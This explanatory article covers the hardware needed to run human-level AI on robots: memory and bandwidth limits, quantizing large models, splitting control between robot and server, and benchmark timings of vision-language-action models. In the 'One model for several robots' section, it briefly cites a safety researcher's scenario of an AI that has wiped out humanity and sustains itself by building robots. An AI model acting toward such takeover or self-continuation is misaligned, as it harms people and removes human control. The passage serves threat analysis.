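# Human-level AI on a robot: whether it needs a full copy of itself on board, and how small the model could be made

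## What does it take to run an AI model on a robot?

A robot needs a computer that turns input from its cameras and other sensors into movement. For decades, engineers have written the rules for every movement of factory robots by hand, and a small computer inside the machine is enough to run them. A newer kind of robot runs on large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are related to the models behind chatbots. Such a robot can take an instruction in ordinary language and attempt a task that nobody programmed into it, but it needs far more memory, computing speed and electric power.

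A robot with human-level AI could carry the whole model on board, carry a smaller version, or receive commands over a network from a model in a data centre. Chatbot developers train the model first and then find hardware to run it, and a slow answer is still useful. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that robot builders instead start with the computer the robot can carry and then look for a model that fits. A late command is useless because the scene has changed, and the manufacturer has to pay for a computer in every robot it sells.

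"Human-level" here means that an AI can do a person's mental work, which includes understanding a situation, reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, and making and revising a plan. Some authors set the bar at an ordinary professional, others at John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computer design. The choice matters for hardware because a model that matches an ordinary professional may be much smaller than one that matches von Neumann. Nobody knows how large either would have to be, so any calculation has to start from existing models.

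A "full copy" of a model is the complete model in its original numerical precision, able to run without outside help. A compressed version is not a full copy, nor is one that must send hard questions to a server.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a long calculation that uses learned numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs are good, and then they normally stay fixed. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Chiam and colleagues put most of the leading robot models at roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the leading language models have reached the trillions.

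Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Images are also turned into tokens, and a robot's computer typically reduces each camera frame to between tens and a few hundred of them, according to Chiam and colleagues.

Precision is the number of bits (binary digits) that the computer uses for each parameter. Eight bits make a byte. Many developers publish their models at 16 bits, often in a format called BF16. Quantization reduces the number of bits per parameter, so the model takes less space but each number is less precise.

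In a dense model, every parameter takes part in producing every token. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a single token are called active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of the total. The others must still be in memory, because the next token may go through them.

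The chip's memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read from its memory each second. Its FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the number of additions and multiplications on non-integer numbers it can do each second.

### Two formulas

The space that a model's parameters occupy follows from their number and their precision:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

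For MiniMax M3, an open model with about 428 billion parameters, the formula gives 856 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Unsloth's *MiniMax M3*, a guide from a company that prepares compressed versions of open models, lists the uncompressed file at about 855 GB. The formula covers only the parameters. The robot also needs memory for its other software and for the KV cache, the language model's working record of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer.

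The other formula gives an upper limit on writing speed:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A large model does not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the chip has to read all the active parameters from main memory for every token. It cannot start on the next token until it has finished the current one. For a dense model with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, the chip must read 8 GB per token. A chip that reads 273 GB a second could generate at most 34 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Real speeds are lower because the chip must also read the KV cache and never uses its full bandwidth.

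Data centres ease this limit by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user. A robot following a single train of thought gets only one token per pass.

### The computer and the battery

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sells a line of computers for robots called Jetson. The current top model, Jetson Thor, has 128 GB of memory and draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to Chiam and colleagues. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (Huang and Gao, 2026) gives its memory bandwidth as 273 GB/s and its arithmetic speed as about 250 trillion BF16 operations a second. At that bandwidth, Thor needs almost half a second to read its entire memory once, so a dense model that filled the memory could write only about two tokens a second, whatever its precision.

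Huang and Gao, two engineers at Stanford, supply a case in which the bandwidth makes the difference. They trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, to dock a simulated rover with a landing module on the Moon. Its main part is a language-and-vision model of 4 billion parameters. They ran it on a desktop graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, and then estimated the shortest possible time per decision on both chips. For each block of the network they worked out how long the arithmetic would take and how long the memory traffic would take, kept the longer of the two, and added up the results:

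time = sum over all blocks of the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

The desktop card took 108 milliseconds and Thor took 340. Thor is rated for more arithmetic, at 250 trillion operations a second against the card's 210 trillion, but it was limited by how fast it could read memory. The card reads 1,792 GB a second, more than six times as much as Thor, so its limit was arithmetic. The card can draw up to 575 watts.

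These are theoretical minimums, and Huang and Gao did not run the model on Thor itself. On the desktop card, a whole decision took a measured 225 milliseconds, including 183 for the main network, so a real Thor would probably also take much longer than estimated. Even at 340 milliseconds, the rover, at its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, travels 27 centimetres between an image and the decision based on it. That may be tolerable on the Moon but would be less so in a kitchen.

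Chiam and colleagues argue that arithmetic speed often limits robot models before memory bandwidth does, because a robot takes in a steady stream of images and puts out short commands. The chip can process all the tokens of an image in parallel, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. Their clearest example is robot models that generate video of the predicted future and derive the movement from it. Current language models, by contrast, do their step-by-step reasoning in tokens, which they generate one at a time, reading the parameters from memory again for each. The bandwidth formula is therefore the relevant one for a robot that has to do difficult reasoning on board.

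Electric power is the other constraint. According to Chiam and colleagues, a humanoid robot stores about 2 kWh in its battery and draws a few hundred watts in normal motion and a kilowatt or two at peak. Most AI work runs on a type of processor called a GPU, and one NVIDIA Blackwell data-centre GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kW and needs liquid cooling.

The claim that such a chip would drain the battery "in minutes" is a little strong for a single GPU. At 1.3 kW, 2 kWh lasts about an hour and a half with the robot standing still, and about 75 minutes if the body draws another 300 watts. Thor alone, at its full 130 watts, would take about 15 hours to drain the same battery. The GPU would still use several times as much power as the robot's body, and the robot would have to carry the GPU's cooling system.

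### A worked example: Mistral Large 4

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders cannot apply the formulas to them. They can apply the formulas to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One of the largest is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

This model is a stand-in for a human-level model in size only, and it trails the best closed models. Mistral reports that, in blind comparisons of answers to coding prompts, graders preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 22% of cases.

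Mistral's announcement gives the model's size as 1 trillion parameters. *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, cites technical documentation that puts it at 1.05 trillion in total and 49 billion active. After the company released the parameters on 29 October 2026, *Mistral Large 4*, an article from Austria's news.at, cited a model card with about 52 billion active parameters. By that article's account, each token passes through four of 128 experts, plus one expert that all tokens share. The gap between 49 and 52 billion barely affects the result, and may come from what each count includes, such as the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

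The table applies both formulas to the model, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The model does not fit into Thor's memory, but the last column shows how fast Thor could generate text if it did.

| Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Multiple of Thor's 128 GB | Ceiling on Thor, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 16 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 8 | 5.6 |
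| 4 | 525 GB | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 263 GB | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 131 GB | 1 | 45 |

At 4 bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of four Thors. Even at one bit each, the least a stored parameter can take, the model would need about 131 GB. That would use all of Thor's memory, leaving none for the KV cache or the software that runs the robot's body.

Actual files are larger than the formula suggests. *Mistral Large 4*, Lautier's article for the French site Mac4Ever, lists the 4-bit version at about 610 GB. It also lists more heavily compressed files by Unsloth, with "2-bit" versions at 302 to 378 GB and a "1-bit" version at 233 GB. The "1-bit" file works out to almost 1.8 bits per parameter.

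The labels describe only part of the network. Unsloth writes in *Llama 4*, its guide to an older model, that it compresses the experts most and leaves other layers at 4 or 6 bits to protect accuracy. Low-precision formats also need some extra storage. For example, NVIDIA's 4-bit format for its Blackwell chips includes 8-bit scaling factors, which help recover the range that 4-bit numbers lack. So the smallest Mistral file in circulation is nearly twice the size of Thor's memory. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much the compression reduces the model's ability.

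Mistral's hardware requirements are much higher. Lautier reports that the 4-bit version requires four Blackwell GPUs. At 1.2 to 1.4 kW each, they would draw around 5 kW and drain a humanoid's battery in less than half an hour, so "in minutes" is right for this model.

Speed would be a problem even if Thor had four or five times the memory. At 4 bits, the 49 billion active parameters take up 24.5 GB, so Thor's memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second allows at most about 11 tokens a second. With 52 billion active parameters, the limit would be 10.5. The mixture-of-experts design already helps a great deal, since a dense model of the same total size would produce only one token every two seconds. Arithmetic wouldn't limit the speed. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so Thor's 250 trillion operations a second would be enough for about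 2,500 tokens a second.

Eleven tokens a second is about eight English words a second, which is faster than most people talk and would be enough for conversation. It is slow for reasoning, because current models often write out thousands of tokens before they answer a hard question, and each thousand would take about a minute and a half. According to Chiam and colleagues, the part of a robot's control system that decides what to do next should update a few times a second. At three updates a second, the model could generate fewer than four tokens per update.

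Camera images add a further delay. The chip can process the few hundred tokens of a frame together, but different tokens go to different experts. If they spread evenly, a single frame uses nearly every expert, so the chip has to read almost the entire 525 GB instead of 24.5 GB. At Thor's bandwidth, that takes about 1.9 seconds before the model can start responding.

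## Does the whole model have to be on the robot?

A trillion-parameter model does not fit on today's robot computers, but it may not need to. A robot can leave all of its control to a server, or run the fast part on board and leave only the slow part to the server.

The mixed arrangement is possible because many robot models already have two parts. The planning layer interprets the scene and the instruction and decides what to do next, and the action layer turns that decision into movement. According to Chiam and colleagues, the planning layer can tolerate the delay of a wireless connection because it updates only a few times a second, but the action layer can't because it updates hundreds of times a second. Planning also needs more computing power, so it benefits more from running in a data centre.

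How much planning a robot needs depends on its job. A machine that repeats one narrow task needs little planning, and its whole model can be small enough to fit on board. A robot with human-level AI would need a very large planning layer, but its action layer might not have to grow much.

### One control cycle

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has described its π0.7 model in enough detail to follow one cycle from camera to motors. The model has 5 billion parameters and controls robot arms that fold laundry and work in kitchens. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second. The first three steps below follow *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

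1. A planning model looks at the camera images and the overall task, such as cleaning the kitchen, and writes a short instruction, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator with 14 billion parameters can then draw what the cameras should see once the robot has done this. Drawing the images takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The robot keeps moving in the meantime.
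2. The action model combines the latest camera images with the latest instruction and drawings, and produces the next 50 movement commands. This takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on one H100.
3. The robot carries out one command every 20 milliseconds. After 15 or 25 commands it requests a new set, and it continues with the old set until the new one arrives.
4. A simple controller adjusts the motors to bring each joint to its target position. A robot with legs also has to keep its balance. In the humanoid described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a separate network of 10 million parameters does this 1,000 times a second.

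The first step can run more than a second late without stopping the robot. The last step has to run on board, because a new command is due every millisecond and even a good Wi-Fi link takes longer than that. It needs little memory, since its 10 million parameters take up only 20 MB at 16 bits each.

The middle steps tolerate some delay because the action model produces many commands at once, in a set called an action chunk. A chunk of 50 commands lasts one second, so the robot can carry it out while the server computes the next one. Physical Intelligence argues that any real-time system built on these models needs to overlap movement and computation in this way.

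Each new chunk has to fit with the last, but by the time it arrives, the robot has moved from the position in which it took the images. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes the pauses and jerky movements that result where one chunk meets the next. π0.7 avoids them by taking into account the commands the robot will carry out during the delay, so that the new chunk continues from there. Its developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training. If computation takes 127 milliseconds, that leaves 113 for network delay.

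Chunks also slow the robot's reactions. Suppose a cup slips just after the robot has taken its images. If the robot carries out 25 commands per chunk, half a second passes before it requests a new chunk, and the corrected movement arrives up to 127 milliseconds after that. Requesting chunks more often shortens the wait but requires more computing.

### How far away can the computer be?

To compare locations, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, built a calculator called VLA-Perf. It estimates computing time in the same way as Huang and Gao did for the lunar rover. For every transfer over a network it adds

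transfer time = network delay + bytes sent ÷ network bandwidth

The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, applied it to π0, an early Physical Intelligence model with 2.7 billion parameters and input from three cameras. On Jetson Thor, one pass takes about 53 milliseconds, or 19 passes a second: 6 milliseconds to process the images, 20 for the language model and 26 to generate the movement. A B100, a data-centre GPU, takes only 3.2 milliseconds per pass, which leaves plenty of time to send data over the network.

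| Where π0 runs | Connection | Time from image to commands | Passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Thor) | none | 53 ms | 19 |
| Nearby server (B100) | fast cable | 3.3 ms | 301 |
| Nearby server (B100) | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 120 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 28 ms | 36 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 4G | 73 ms | 14 |
| Cloud (B100) | cable, fast route | 23 ms | 43 |
| Cloud (B100) | 4G, slow route | 273 ms | 3.7 |

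The server is faster than the robot's own computer, except over 4G. Jiang and colleagues found that even an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, is faster over Wi-Fi than the robot's onboard Thor computer.

These figures are best cases. In the researchers' own check, a carefully tuned version of π0 on an RTX 4090 reached 73 to 83% of the speed VLA-Perf predicted. The network figures are also constants, whereas real wireless delays vary from moment to moment.

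Larger models widen the gap. Jiang and colleagues modelled the performance of scaled-up versions of π0 that nobody has trained. Thor would run a version with 16.7 billion parameters at about two passes a second. A version with 81 billion would no longer fit into Thor's memory at 16 bits, but a B100 would still run it at almost ten passes a second.

The network matters even less for a model that reasons in words. If Thor could hold Mistral Large 4, it would write at most about 11 tokens a second, so a slow network round trip of 200 milliseconds would take about as long as writing two tokens. A server that writes even slightly faster would make up for that delay within the first few sentences.

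Jiang and colleagues also tried running π0's language model on the server and its action part on the robot. This was always slower than running everything on the server, and usually slower than running everything on Thor. The action part needs the language model's KV cache in every cycle, and sending it takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G.

Putting the planning layer in a data centre is a different kind of split, so that result need not count against it. In the arrangement that Chiam and colleagues favour, the action layer keeps following the most recent plan instead of waiting for the server. A plan can also be very small. "Open the fridge door" takes up a few bytes, while a KV cache takes up millions. A model can therefore be divided between robot and server if little data has to cross the network and the part on the robot can keep working without the connection.

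### Where robot makers put their models

Figure, which builds humanoid robots, says its Helix model handles perception, movement and reasoning "on board and in real time". According to *Your robot can't be smart, fast, and free*, an opinion article in The Next Web, the first version of Helix combined a planning layer of about 7 billion parameters, running 7 to 9 times a second, with an action layer of 80 million parameters, running 200 times a second. The newer Helix 02 added the balance network.

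The company Figure reports that, in its own demonstration, a robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in one four-minute run, with 61 separate actions and no human help. If the run is representative, a robot can do long household routines without a data centre. But it is little evidence of how a robot would handle unfamiliar problems, for which it would need human-level reasoning.

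Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 off-board on an H100, but at 5 billion parameters the model is small enough for a robot to carry. Modal, which supplies the company with cloud computing, describes a GPU attached to each robot as the standard local set-up for Physical Intelligence's models. It claims that moving the computing to its servers added only 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay. Modal has a commercial interest in reporting a low number, but this one is in line with the faster connections in VLA-Perf.

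NVIDIA's DreamZero depends much more on off-board hardware. It has 14 billion parameters and generates a video of what should happen next together with the matching movements. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that a simple implementation on one GPU took 5.7 seconds to produce a 1.6-second chunk of movement, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. They cut this to about 150 milliseconds by dividing the work between two GB200 GPUs, lowering the precision and reducing the number of refinement steps per chunk from 16 to one. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a Thor would produce less than one chunk a second.

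The extra hardware lets the robot run a more adaptable model. On familiar tasks with new objects in new places, DreamZero completed 62% of the work on average, against 27% for the best conventional model that Ye and colleagues tested. On tasks absent from its training, such as untying shoelaces, it completed 40%, against 16%. The models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from size.

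### One model for several robots

Unlike a computer on board a robot, a server can work for many robots in turn. Chiam and colleagues tested how many DreamZero robots one B300, a newer data-centre GPU, could serve. They ran the model on a real B300 and assumed a network round trip of 10 milliseconds, which means the GPU is on the same site as the robots. Each chunk contains 1.6 seconds of motion, so a robot stops if the next chunk takes longer than that to arrive.

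The GPU could serve seven robots. With seven, 99% of the replies arrived within 1.16 seconds, and no robot ran out of commands.

The result is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. Chiam and colleagues used a single refinement step per chunk, as Ye and colleagues did, but without the retraining that prepares the model for it, and they did not check whether the resulting movements still accomplished anything. The robots would also react slowly. If one chunk takes about 150 milliseconds and the GPU serves seven robots one after another, each robot gets a new chunk about once a second. That is often enough to keep a robot moving, but it could still fail to catch a falling cup. Ye and colleagues were aiming for less than 200 milliseconds.

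Sharing a GPU also saves only a modest amount of hardware. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a shared GPU uses less chip area than one Thor per robot once about seven robots share it, and less memory once about five do. But the Thors could not run DreamZero at a useful speed, so the shared GPU lets the robots use a more capable model for about the same amount of silicon.

A smaller model could serve more robots. Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 takes 3.2 milliseconds per pass on a B100, so one GPU could in theory give about 30 robots ten updates a second each. Chiam and colleagues expect further gains for such models from processing several robots' requests together. VLA-Perf suggests that these gains would be limited, because arithmetic speed is already the limiting factor for about 70% of the computing time on a B100, and combining requests does not reduce the arithmetic.

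In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how robots could share a human-level AI using less hardware. He considers whether an AI that had wiped out humanity could keep itself running. It might start with one server, a solar cell and one remotely operated robot, which would build more robots from salvaged parts. The plan fails if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it.

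Byrnes adds in a footnote that one AI could steer several robots at the same time. It could build a simpler autopilot for basic movements, which would turn to the AI only for tricky decisions. The number of robots that one AI can look after then depends on how often they need it:

robots per AI ≤ 1 ÷ share of the time each robot needs the AI

If a robot needed 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, it would take up 5% of an AI's time, so one AI could steer at most 20 robots. The real number would be lower, because some robots would need help at the same moment and have to wait.

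Byrnes regards this as a detail, since it only divides the number of GPUs by a constant. That is reasonable for his question, because the estimates he is comparing differ by a factor of thousands. It matters more to someone designing a robot, because twenty robots could share one human-level model without any of them having to carry it.

But the autopilot has to recognise when a decision is tricky. If it mistakes bleach for water, nothing prompts it to call for help. It therefore needs some judgement of its own, and the more it needs, the larger the model on the robot has to be. Byrnes does not estimate how much judgement it needs.

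### What if the connection is bad?

Variation in network delay, called jitter, can be worse than a long but steady delay. The Next Web gives a rule for deciding whether a control loop can run over a network:

typical delay + k × standard deviation of the delay ≤ time available

Here k is a safety factor, which is larger for loops that have to be more reliable. The article, which takes its figures from other studies, allows 1 to 10 milliseconds for motor control and emergency stops, 30 to 100 milliseconds for detecting and tracking objects, and 1 to 10 seconds for planning. Long-distance connections take roughly 30 to 300 milliseconds, which makes them too slow for motor control, unreliable for tracking, and fast enough for planning.

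The article also reports that people can operate a robot remotely with a steady network delay of 100 milliseconds, but a delay that varies between 30 and 200 makes the robot jerk. π0.7 would probably have the same problem. Its computing takes 127 milliseconds, so a steady network delay of 100 brings the total to 227, just within the 240 used in training. A delay of 200 brings the total to 327. The robot would still have commands left to carry out, but the model would be working outside the range it was trained for.

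Mobile robots also have to switch between Wi-Fi access points, or from Wi-Fi to 5G. Chiam and colleagues warn that a typical switch interrupts the connection for longer than the time available.

Camera images are the largest load on the network. The Next Web calculates that one uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 1.5 gigabits a second, while Jiang and colleagues assume that a 5G connection can upload only 80 megabits a second. But robot models need far less data than full video. π0.7 takes up to four images of 448 by 448 pixels, which total about 2.4 MB uncompressed. Uploading them over that 5G connection would take 240 milliseconds, which is all the available time. Compressing them to a tenth of the size would reduce this to 24 milliseconds. Limited bandwidth is therefore a reason to shrink and compress images on the robot, but not to put the whole model there.

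A lost connection is more serious. Chiam and colleagues say that an off-board system needs timers that detect late replies, regular signals that confirm the link is working, an age limit beyond which the robot ignores remote commands, and a simple controller that takes over when the link fails. NVIDIA's product page *Humanoid Robots* also says that humanoids need powerful on-board computers so that their safety does not depend on the cloud. NVIDIA sells those computers, but the same reasoning applies to any machine that could injure someone by falling on them.

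Safety does not usually require the large model. A robot on wheels can brake and wait. A humanoid has to stay upright, which takes a balance controller, not a planner. Safety is harder when stopping is dangerous, for example when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil or helping someone down the stairs. The robot then needs enough ability on board to put down the pan or help the person to the bottom. These skills are few compared with everything a human-level model can do, and developers can train and test them in advance.

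Some robots work in places with no connection. The Next Web's example is an underwater robot that detects and tracks objects on board and uses a large model only after it has surfaced or passed its data on. Even there, the large model doesn't have to be inside the robot. Many underwater vehicles are attached by cable to a ship, which could carry the server. Mars is too far away for remote control from Earth, since a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, but a lander could carry a server for nearby rovers.

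### When a full copy has to be on board

A robot needs a full copy of the model on board only if it will be out of reach of every suitable server, will face problems during that time that a smaller on-board model can't solve, and can't safely wait for the connection to return.

Few jobs meet all of these conditions. A household or factory robot can use a server in the same building, so its owner does not have to depend on a cloud company or send it pictures of the home. A survey robot in a cave may be cut off for hours, but it can usually turn back when it meets something it does not understand. The case for carrying the whole model is stronger for a robot whose connection an enemy is jamming, or for a rescue robot deep in a collapsed building, where a trapped person may not survive the wait.

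The more the smaller model can do, the less often such a robot would need the full copy. If a model that fits on Thor could handle nearly every emergency, even the rescue robot could do without a full copy.

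## What can today's robot computers run?

Current robot computers can run vision-language-action models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and some of these models are fast enough to keep a robot arm moving without pauses. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report the widest set of measurements in *VLA-HWBench*. They timed 18 open models on two computers that a robot could carry, and found that a model's size is a poor guide to its speed.

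The two computers were Jetson Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. The AMD computer has the same 128 GB of memory as Thor and nearly the same memory bandwidth, at 256 GB a second, but less than a quarter of the arithmetic speed. Every model received the same input from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The input was two small camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction.

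### Seven stages from image to movement

Xu and colleagues divided each call to a model into seven stages and timed them separately:

1. Preprocessing: the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, resizes the images and turns the instruction into tokens.
2. Copying: the computer passes this input to the GPU.
3. Vision encoding: the GPU turns the images into tokens.
4. Prefill: the language model processes all the tokens together and fills its KV cache.
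5. Action generation: the model produces a chunk of movement commands.
6. Postprocessing: the CPU converts the commands into units that the robot uses.
7. Residual: this is any time left over, such as the gaps while the software starts the next stage.

Action generation took the longest in 14 of the 19 tests on Thor. (One model can produce commands in two ways, so 18 models gave 19 tests.) Its length follows a simple rule:

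time for action generation ≈ number of steps × time per step

The number of steps depends on the model's design. Models that use flow matching start with random numbers and refine them into a whole chunk of commands in a few steps. Models that use parallel decoding produce the chunk in a single step. Other models generate commands one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text, and some generate a chain of reasoning first.

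The table lists ten of the 19 tests in order of model size. Xu and colleagues measured these times with each model's standard software, before any optional tuning.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | How it produces commands | Time on Thor | Time on AMD | Commands per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 | flow matching | 191 ms | 140 ms | 50 |
| X-VLA | 0.88 | flow matching | 77 ms | 206 ms | 30 |
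| VLA-Adapter | 1.47 | parallel decoding | 93 ms | 114 ms | 8 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.92 | reasoning first | 2,396 ms | 5,828 ms | 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.14 | flow matching | 119 ms | 297 ms | 16 |
| VLA-0 | 3.75 | token by token | 6,293 ms | 17,889 ms | 8 |
| π0.5 | 4.14 | flow matching | 405 ms | 781 ms | 50 |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 5.45 | reasoning first | 4,457 ms | 6,188 ms | 10 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 7.54 | parallel decoding | 129 ms | 446 ms | 8 |
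| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.71 | parallel decoding | 250 ms | 495 ms | 8 |

### Is a smaller model faster?

A smaller model often isn't faster. SmolVLA, the smallest model in the test, took longer on Thor than SimpleVLA-RL, which has almost 17 times as many parameters. This is partly because SmolVLA processes three image slots and SimpleVLA-RL only one. VLA-0 was 53 times slower than GR00T N1.7, although the two are close in size.

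Xu and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of parameter count and latency across all the models. Parameter count explained 9% of the variance in latency on Thor and 15% on the AMD computer. The number of action-generation steps accounted for most of the large differences in latency.

VLA-0 shows why the steps matter so much. It writes its commands as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens, and Thor takes about 30 milliseconds to generate each one. The bandwidth formula gives a minimum of 27 milliseconds per token, the time Thor takes to read 7.5 GB (3.75 billion parameters at 16 bits each). Better software could therefore save little time on Thor unless it reduced the number of tokens or bytes per parameter.

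A flow-matching model avoids most of this reading. In π0.5, each refinement step uses only about 320 million of the 4.1 billion parameters, and the chip reads the rest once per call. The total parameter count therefore does not show how much the chip has to read.

Shrinking a model can still help. The models compared here have different designs, and a smaller version of the same design usually has less to compute. For example, the VLA-Perf calculator predicted that Thor would run a scaled-up π0 much more slowly. The compared models also range only from 0.45 to 8 billion parameters, and size would matter far more in a comparison with a trillion-parameter model.

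With the standard software, the smaller model also lost some of its speed advantage. One refinement step took 14.5 milliseconds in SmolVLA and 14.7 in π0.5, although π0.5 is nine times larger. Xu and colleagues then used a compiler, a program that combines many small GPU operations into a few large ones, which cut the step to 2.7 milliseconds in SmolVLA and 6.5 in π0.5. Much of the earlier time had gone into starting operations, which takes about as long for a small model as for a large one.

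Further tuning with a compiler, specialised software and 4-bit parameters cut the time for π0.5 on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds in a version of the test with shorter chunks. The time for GR00T N1.7 fell from 119 to 46 milliseconds. At that speed, 39% of GR00T's time went on CPU preprocessing, which a faster GPU would not shorten. A third of that preprocessing time was spent waking idle processor cores.

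These gains have two limitations. The specialised 4-bit software exists for only two of the 18 models, and only on NVIDIA's hardware. Xu and colleagues also found that the commands before and after tuning were usually very similar, but they did not check whether the robot still completed its tasks. Even without the 4-bit parameters, two compiled runs of π0.5 could produce opposite gripper commands, one to open it and the other to close it.

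### Fast enough for what?

LIBERO's simulated arm carries out 20 commands a second, so a model keeps up if it takes less than 50 milliseconds per command. Ten of the 19 tests on Thor met this limit, including π0.5, which produces 50 commands in 405 milliseconds, or about eight milliseconds each.

Chunks this long still slow the robot's reactions. By the time the arm has carried out all 50 commands, the images used to choose them are almost three seconds old.

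Apart from VLA-0, the models that reason before they act did worst on this measure. MolmoAct2-Think took almost four and a half seconds to produce ten commands, which cover half a second. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds, but only 142 milliseconds when Xu and colleagues made it skip its reasoning. They point out that someone would still have to test how well the robot performs without reasoning. For a robot with human-level AI, the reasoning is worth keeping, so it belongs in the planning layer.

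### Older and smaller computers

Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor, reads about 205 GB a second from memory and draws up to 60 watts. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (Taherin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four data-centre GPUs, using five families of models, two of which the researchers had developed themselves.

OpenVLA, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, produced 1.2 commands a second on Orin. The fastest version of VOTE, the team's own model, produced about 56 with a language model of the same size. It also completed 94% of the LIBERO tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA. It ran 8.5 times faster on an H100 than on Orin, but produced only 32 commands a second on a V100, an older data-centre GPU.

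The improvement comes from generating fewer tokens. OpenVLA generates several tokens for each movement. *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Taherin and colleagues, 2025) describes VOTE, which generates one special token, from which a small added network computes 8 or 16 commands at once. In the paper's measurements on Orin, OpenVLA took 836 milliseconds to produce one command, while VOTE took 346 milliseconds to produce 16. Although SpatialVLA has only 4 billion parameters, it took 1,949 milliseconds to produce four commands, partly because it adds 3D information to its images. CogACT needed 29 GB on a desktop card and ran out of memory on Orin.

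Using a smaller language model was less successful. Taherin and colleagues built QwenVLA, which has 2.6 billion parameters. It uses the same image encoders and method of producing commands as OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion. QwenVLA needed 7.4 GB of memory instead of 19.2 GB, but its average success rate was 78.8%, compared with 95.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. The gap was wider on LIBERO's longest tasks, where the rates were 64.6% and 90.7%. The team had trained QwenVLA's vision and language parts on its own choice of data, so size may not explain the whole difference.

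Saving battery power also reduces speed. When Taherin and colleagues lowered Orin's limit from 50 to 30 watts, the computer switched off half of its GPU's processing clusters and slowed the rest. Large models lost more of their speed than small ones.

*LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 256 million parameters stored at 4 bits each, that turns a camera image into a driving command for a robot. It took an average of 150.5 milliseconds per command, or about 6.6 commands a second, and the time hardly varied between runs. The computer is listed as an AGX Orin in the paper's text but as an Orin NX, a smaller computer in the same series, in the results table.

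Williams and colleagues fed the model a sequence of images and measured only how long it took to respond. They did not test whether a robot could complete any task with it, and they describe task-level tests as future work.

LiteVLA-Edge's timing result shows that a small model isn't necessarily fast. VOTE is about 27 times larger and takes just over twice as long per call, but each call produces up to 16 commands instead of one. LiteVLA-Edge's parameters fill about 128 MB, and it writes at most 12 tokens per command. Even at half of AGX Orin's memory bandwidth, reading the parameters for every token would take only about 15 of the 150 milliseconds. The rest must go into processing the image and running the software.

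### What does the on-board version give up?

Google DeepMind makes a large robot model and a smaller one that runs on the robot, and has compared the two directly in its own tests. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) reports results for the first generation but does not give the size of either model.

The on-board model came close to the large one on tests with unfamiliar objects, instructions and movements. It succeeded in roughly 52 to 74% of attempts, compared with roughly 60 to 75% for the large model and between 11 and 36% for the best earlier on-board model. DeepMind also trained the models with fewer than 100 examples on seven new tasks that require skilled hands, such as zipping up a lunch box and pouring salad dressing. The large model then succeeded about 80% of the time and the on-board model about 68%, so the on-board model failed about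 1.6 times as often.

The successor came out in July 2026. Its official data sheet, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), compares it with the first version on two robots new to both. After the most practice, the new version succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on one robot, up from 6.7% for the first version, and in 75.6% on the other, up from 33.3%. This improvement in a year shows that the first version had not reached the limit of what an on-board model can learn.

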